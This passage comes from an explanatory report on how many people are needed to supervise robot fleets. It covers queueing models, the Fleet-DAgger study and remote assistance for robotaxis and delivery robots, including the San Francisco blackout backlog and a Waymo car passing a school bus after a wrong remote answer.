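Researchers call this number the *fan-out*. Either halving the interaction time or doubling the neglect time raises it from 20 to 39. A robot that often needs brief help can therefore require as few people as one that needs longer help less often.

### Why queues form before the limit

Robots call for help at irregular times, so two or three may wait at one moment while the person has nothing to do at another. The calculation of a fan-out of 20 leaves this out, because it assumes that each robot calls just as the person finishes with the last. The next table uses a standard queueing model, in which calls arrive at random and vary in length around the averages above. As in the earlier examples, a minute of the person's time costs 1 unit and a minute of robot idle time costs 0.5.

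| Robots per person | Person busy | Average wait for help (min) | Robots working at any moment | Cost per minute of robot work (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48% | 0.7 | 9.2 | 0.15 |
| 15 | 70% | 1.5 | 13.2 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 87% | 3.1 | 16.5 | 0.17 |
| 25 | 96% | 5.9 | 18.3 | 0.24 |
| 30 | Over 99% | 10.1 | 18.9 | 0.35 |

If 20 robots took perfect turns calling one person for help, 19 would always be working. When they call at random, an average of 16.5 are working. Adding five more robots raises that average by less than two and nearly doubles the wait for help. At these prices, the cheapest arrangement is 14 robots per person, well below the limit.

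If two people look after 40 robots together instead of 20 each, a robot that calls for help waits 2.1 minutes rather than 3.1, because one person can take a call while the other is busy. But the model assumes that the robots' problems are unrelated. If a power cut made all 20 robots call one person at once, the last would wait 19 minutes.

### Which robot gets help first

When the robots are still learning, each takeover also produces training data for the whole fleet, so it matters which robots people help. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied fleets whose robots share one policy and learn it by imitating the people who help them. At every step, a program gives each robot a priority score. Anyone who is free helps the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping yet, and stays with it for a minimum number of steps. A robot with a score of zero gets no help even if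 someone is free.

Hoque and colleagues recommend a rule that sends people first to robots that need a reset, because those robots are standing idle. People then help robots in unfamiliar states, which the program detects in the same way as ThriftyDAgger, and after those, robots that seem likely to need a reset soon. Early in training, though, the rule leaves idle robots waiting, because an untrained policy would soon get them stuck again. People instead spend their time on takeovers, which improve the policy.

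The study measures success by the *return on human effort*. For $M$ people and $N$ robots, this is the expected value of

$$\frac{M}{N} \times \frac{\text{total reward of the fleet}}{1 + \text{total time people spend helping}}.$$

Suppose 100 robots complete 5,000 tasks while 10 people help for 20,000 steps. With human time counted in hundreds of steps, as in the experiments, the score is $0.1 \times 5{,}000/201$, or about 2.5. The formula does not include time on standby, so hiring ten more people who never helped would double $M$, the number of people, and therefore the score.

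In simulations with 100 robots and 10 supervisors, the recommended rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. The supervisors were trained programs, not people. Hoque and colleagues then tested the learned policies for another 10,000 steps, with resets but no takeovers.

| Who got help during training | Walking humanoid: successes | Walking humanoid: resets | Hand turning a cube: successes | Hand turning a cube: resets |
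|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended rule | 771 | 289 | 6,033 | 2,344 |
| Robots chosen at random | 746 | 340 | 7,360 | 2,954 |
| Unfamiliar states first, then resets | 618 | 570 | 3,032 | 1,765 |
| Nobody (demonstrations only) | 0 | 11,925 | 70 | 523 |
| The simulated supervisor itself | 894 | 115 | 21,609 | 1,202 |

Random choice used about as much help as the recommended rule and produced a policy that was nearly as good at walking and better at turning the cube. The fleet clearly did more work under the rule while supervisors were helping, but the rule did not always produce a better policy.

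Hoque and colleagues also varied the number of supervisors. With 100 robots, a single supervisor did almost nothing but resets, and the robots failed faster than the supervisor could reset them. In the two walking tasks, 50 supervisors achieved hardly more than 25 did, and ten gave the highest return on human effort.

A physical test used two people, both members of the research team, and four robot arms that pushed cubes. The rule's advantage was small. One likely reason is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so the program can be uncertain about an action when the robot needs no help. The study assumes that people understand each robot's situation at once and switch without delay, which drivers in takeover experiments could not do.

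### Remote help for driverless vehicles

In November 2023, Kyle Vogt, then chief executive of the robotaxi company Cruise, wrote that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a maximum of 25 to 50 cars per person. Cruise said it had about one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 cars, which left spare capacity for calls that came at irregular times.

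Most companies now describe remote help in which the vehicle stays in control. It sends a question, and a remote assistant answers or suggests a path. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that Aurora's driverless trucks must remain safe even if nobody answers, for example by pulling off the motorway. His letter is one of seven that companies sent to US Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

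The fullest figures come from Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 robotaxis. The cars drove over four million miles and provided over 400,000 rides a week. The following averages are calculated from these figures.

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Cars per assistant on duty | 43 |
| Miles driven per hour of an assistant's time | 340 |
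| Rides per hour of an assistant's time | 34 |
| Assistant's time per ride, including waiting | 1.8 minutes |

These averages are compatible with very different request rates. If assistants are busy half the time, the average ride generates three or four requests if each takes 15 seconds, but fewer than 0.5 if each takes two minutes.

Waymo has not published the real rate. Ryan McNamara, its head of operations, writes in the company's letter to Markey that requests per mile have fallen and that answers take seconds on average. He adds that the car resolves most requests itself before an answer arrives. Those requests are false alarms by this report's definitions, but they do little harm as long as assistants have time to spare.

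All seven companies refused to disclose how often people intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility argues in its letter that such numbers are not comparable between companies. The argument has some merit, because the companies define the work differently. Tesla's staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Waymo's can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but had never done so outside training. Zoox's staff, unlike Waymo's, monitor the fleet between requests.

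Even a published figure can reveal little about how much help machines receive. Motional reports that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 per cent in 2026. If the number of other interactions had stayed the same, the total would have fallen by almost nine tenths. But the shares would also have changed this way if other interactions had multiplied.

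Herger (2026) estimates in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* that Waymo's fleet has since grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars. Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026) gives a target of 20,000 cars by the end of 2027. At February's ratio, that fleet would need about 470 assistants on duty, though McNamara expects the need per mile to keep falling. The ratio excludes mechanics, cleaners and the people who collect stranded cars.

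### Ninety-nine per cent of what?

In December 2026, newspapers reported that delivery robots in Seoul complete 99.2 per cent of their travel without human help. The figure comes from an announcement by Woowa Brothers, the company behind the delivery app Baemin, not from a study. The headline of Lee (2026), *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, refers to journeys, but the article gives a share of distance.

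The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month on their own, so people are involved in roughly 56 kilometres. That distance could mean 280 interventions a month if each covered 200 metres, or 2,800 if each covered 20 metres. The time a robot spends waiting motionless for help adds nothing to the distance.

The company has also published figures on staffing. According to Edaily's *배민 로봇 딜리 상용화 2년, 배달 거리 늘고 시간 줄었다* (2026), one controller now handles more than 20 robots, up from two or three at the start. Rojas (2026), in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*, reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their earlier level. If each intervention still takes as long as before, one person could serve up to about eight times as many robots, or 16 to 24, which is consistent with Edaily's figure. But the whole fleet is only a little over 20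 robots, so nobody has yet tested whether one person could handle many more.

Rojas's headline also says that staff steer the robot through every crosswalk. None of the Baemin figures in the article are about crossings, so that claim needs better evidence.

The service runs 14 hours a day, or about 420 hours a month. If people steered the robots for all 56 kilometres at a walking pace of 4 kilometres an hour, they would spend 14 of those hours steering. A controller on duty throughout would spend the rest, about 97 per cent of the time, mostly watching or waiting.

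Distance driven without help, calls per hour and staff per vehicle can rank the same robots in different orders. The next table compares three invented robots, each of which covers 4 kilometres in an hour. The first stops six times an hour and sends a query that a person answers in ten seconds. The second calls once an hour, and a person steers it 100 metres across a junction in two minutes. The third gets stuck once every ten hours, and a person takes half an hour to reach and free it.

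| Robot | Distance driven alone | Calls per hour | Most robots one person can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks short questions | 100% | 6 | 60 |
| Needs steering at junctions | 97.5% | 1 | 30 |
| Gets wedged | 100% | 0.1 | 20 |

The robot that needs steering looks worst when measured by distance, the one that asks questions looks worst by number of calls, and the one that gets stuck needs the most staff.

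Speed also complicates the comparison. Serve Robotics, which runs more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, announced that new software had cut interventions by a third and raised speeds by more than half in crowded places, as Rojas reports. If the reduction is per kilometre, a robot that drives 50 per cent faster would still need the same number of interventions per hour, so its supervisor would be just as busy, although the robot would deliver more.

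Miles are also an awkward unit for measuring how often robotaxis need help. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). If cars need help most when picking people up or dropping them off, these empty miles lower the rate of help per mile even though each ride needs just as much.

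Staffing ratios can also reflect the law. According to the website Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, regardless of how capable the cars were.

### When the answers came late

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Early in the blackout, the cars had few problems. A Waymo director later told city supervisors at a hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco that, by evening, more cars were meeting dark signals and sending requests.

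Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to congestion. The company also points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports that the underlying Waymo data describe nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so one car may account for several. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

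The emergency services could not get through either. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) notes that a California law gives companies until 1 July 2026 to have a person answer such lines within 30 seconds.

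Asking for confirmation makes sense when assistants have time to spare, because a call then takes almost no time from other work. In a backlog, each call also delays the other cars in the queue. This raises $c$, the penalty for a call in the earlier rule, so a car should be surer that it needs help before it asks. Waymo told the supervisors that it had since changed its software so that cars handle dark signals better, and that it had improved staffing for large incidents. In its letter to Markey, Zoox describes another remedy, offering fewer robotaxis when its remote staff are too busy.

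More staff might not have been enough. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require freeing particular cars first. The Fleet-DAgger study and the queueing model above both assume that robots do not affect one another. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many assistants it had per car, so outsiders cannot calculate how many more people it would have needed.

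### When the answer was wrong

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A person in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash. These details come from NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account that does not yet give a cause.

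The car called for help at a reasonable moment and stood safely until it received the answer. The failure was neither a missed call nor a false alarm, so a better detector would not have prevented it.

In the weeks after the incident, all seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles reject unsafe advice. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and reject it if it would hit a cyclist. In Austin, though, the assistant supplied the fact the car was uncertain about, so the car had little to check the answer against.

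Markey's office asks whether the assistant held a US driving licence and whether the images arrived too late. The lack of a licence seems an unlikely explanation, since Waymo's assistants without US licences work in the Philippines. The NTSB has not determined whether the images arrived too late. The assistant may instead have misread the scene, as the drivers of the five other vehicles that passed the bus may have done. Short interactions let one person serve more cars, but they leave that person little time to understand a street they have only just seen.

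### What the machines learn from help

These fleets provide evidence about supervision, but little about reinforcement learning. None of the companies' letters describes a vehicle that updates its policy by trial and error while it carries passengers or goods. Waymo checks its system at each software release. Motional reports that path plans reviewed by its remote staff can become training data. According to *배민 배달로봇 '딜리', AI로 골목길 배우고 가상도로서 실력 검증* (류, 2026), Woowa Brothers trains its robots on data from real streets and tests them on virtual streets first, which shortened outdoor testing by 40 per cent.

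A correction may therefore lengthen the neglect time only after the next software release. Between releases, a company can measure how often its robots call for help and plan shifts accordingly. The neglect time of a robot that learns continuously keeps changing and may be only seconds early in training, so a mature fleet's staffing ratio is a poor guide to how many learning robots one person could supervise.

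Figures are even harder to find for warehouses and homes. Hoque and colleagues name Amazon, Nimble and Plus One as companies whose warehouse robots get help from remote staff, but don't say how many people or calls are involved. For humanoids, much of the human work comes before service begins, so a count of robots per supervisor in service would leave it out. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker, Fernando Flores, who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train the robots.
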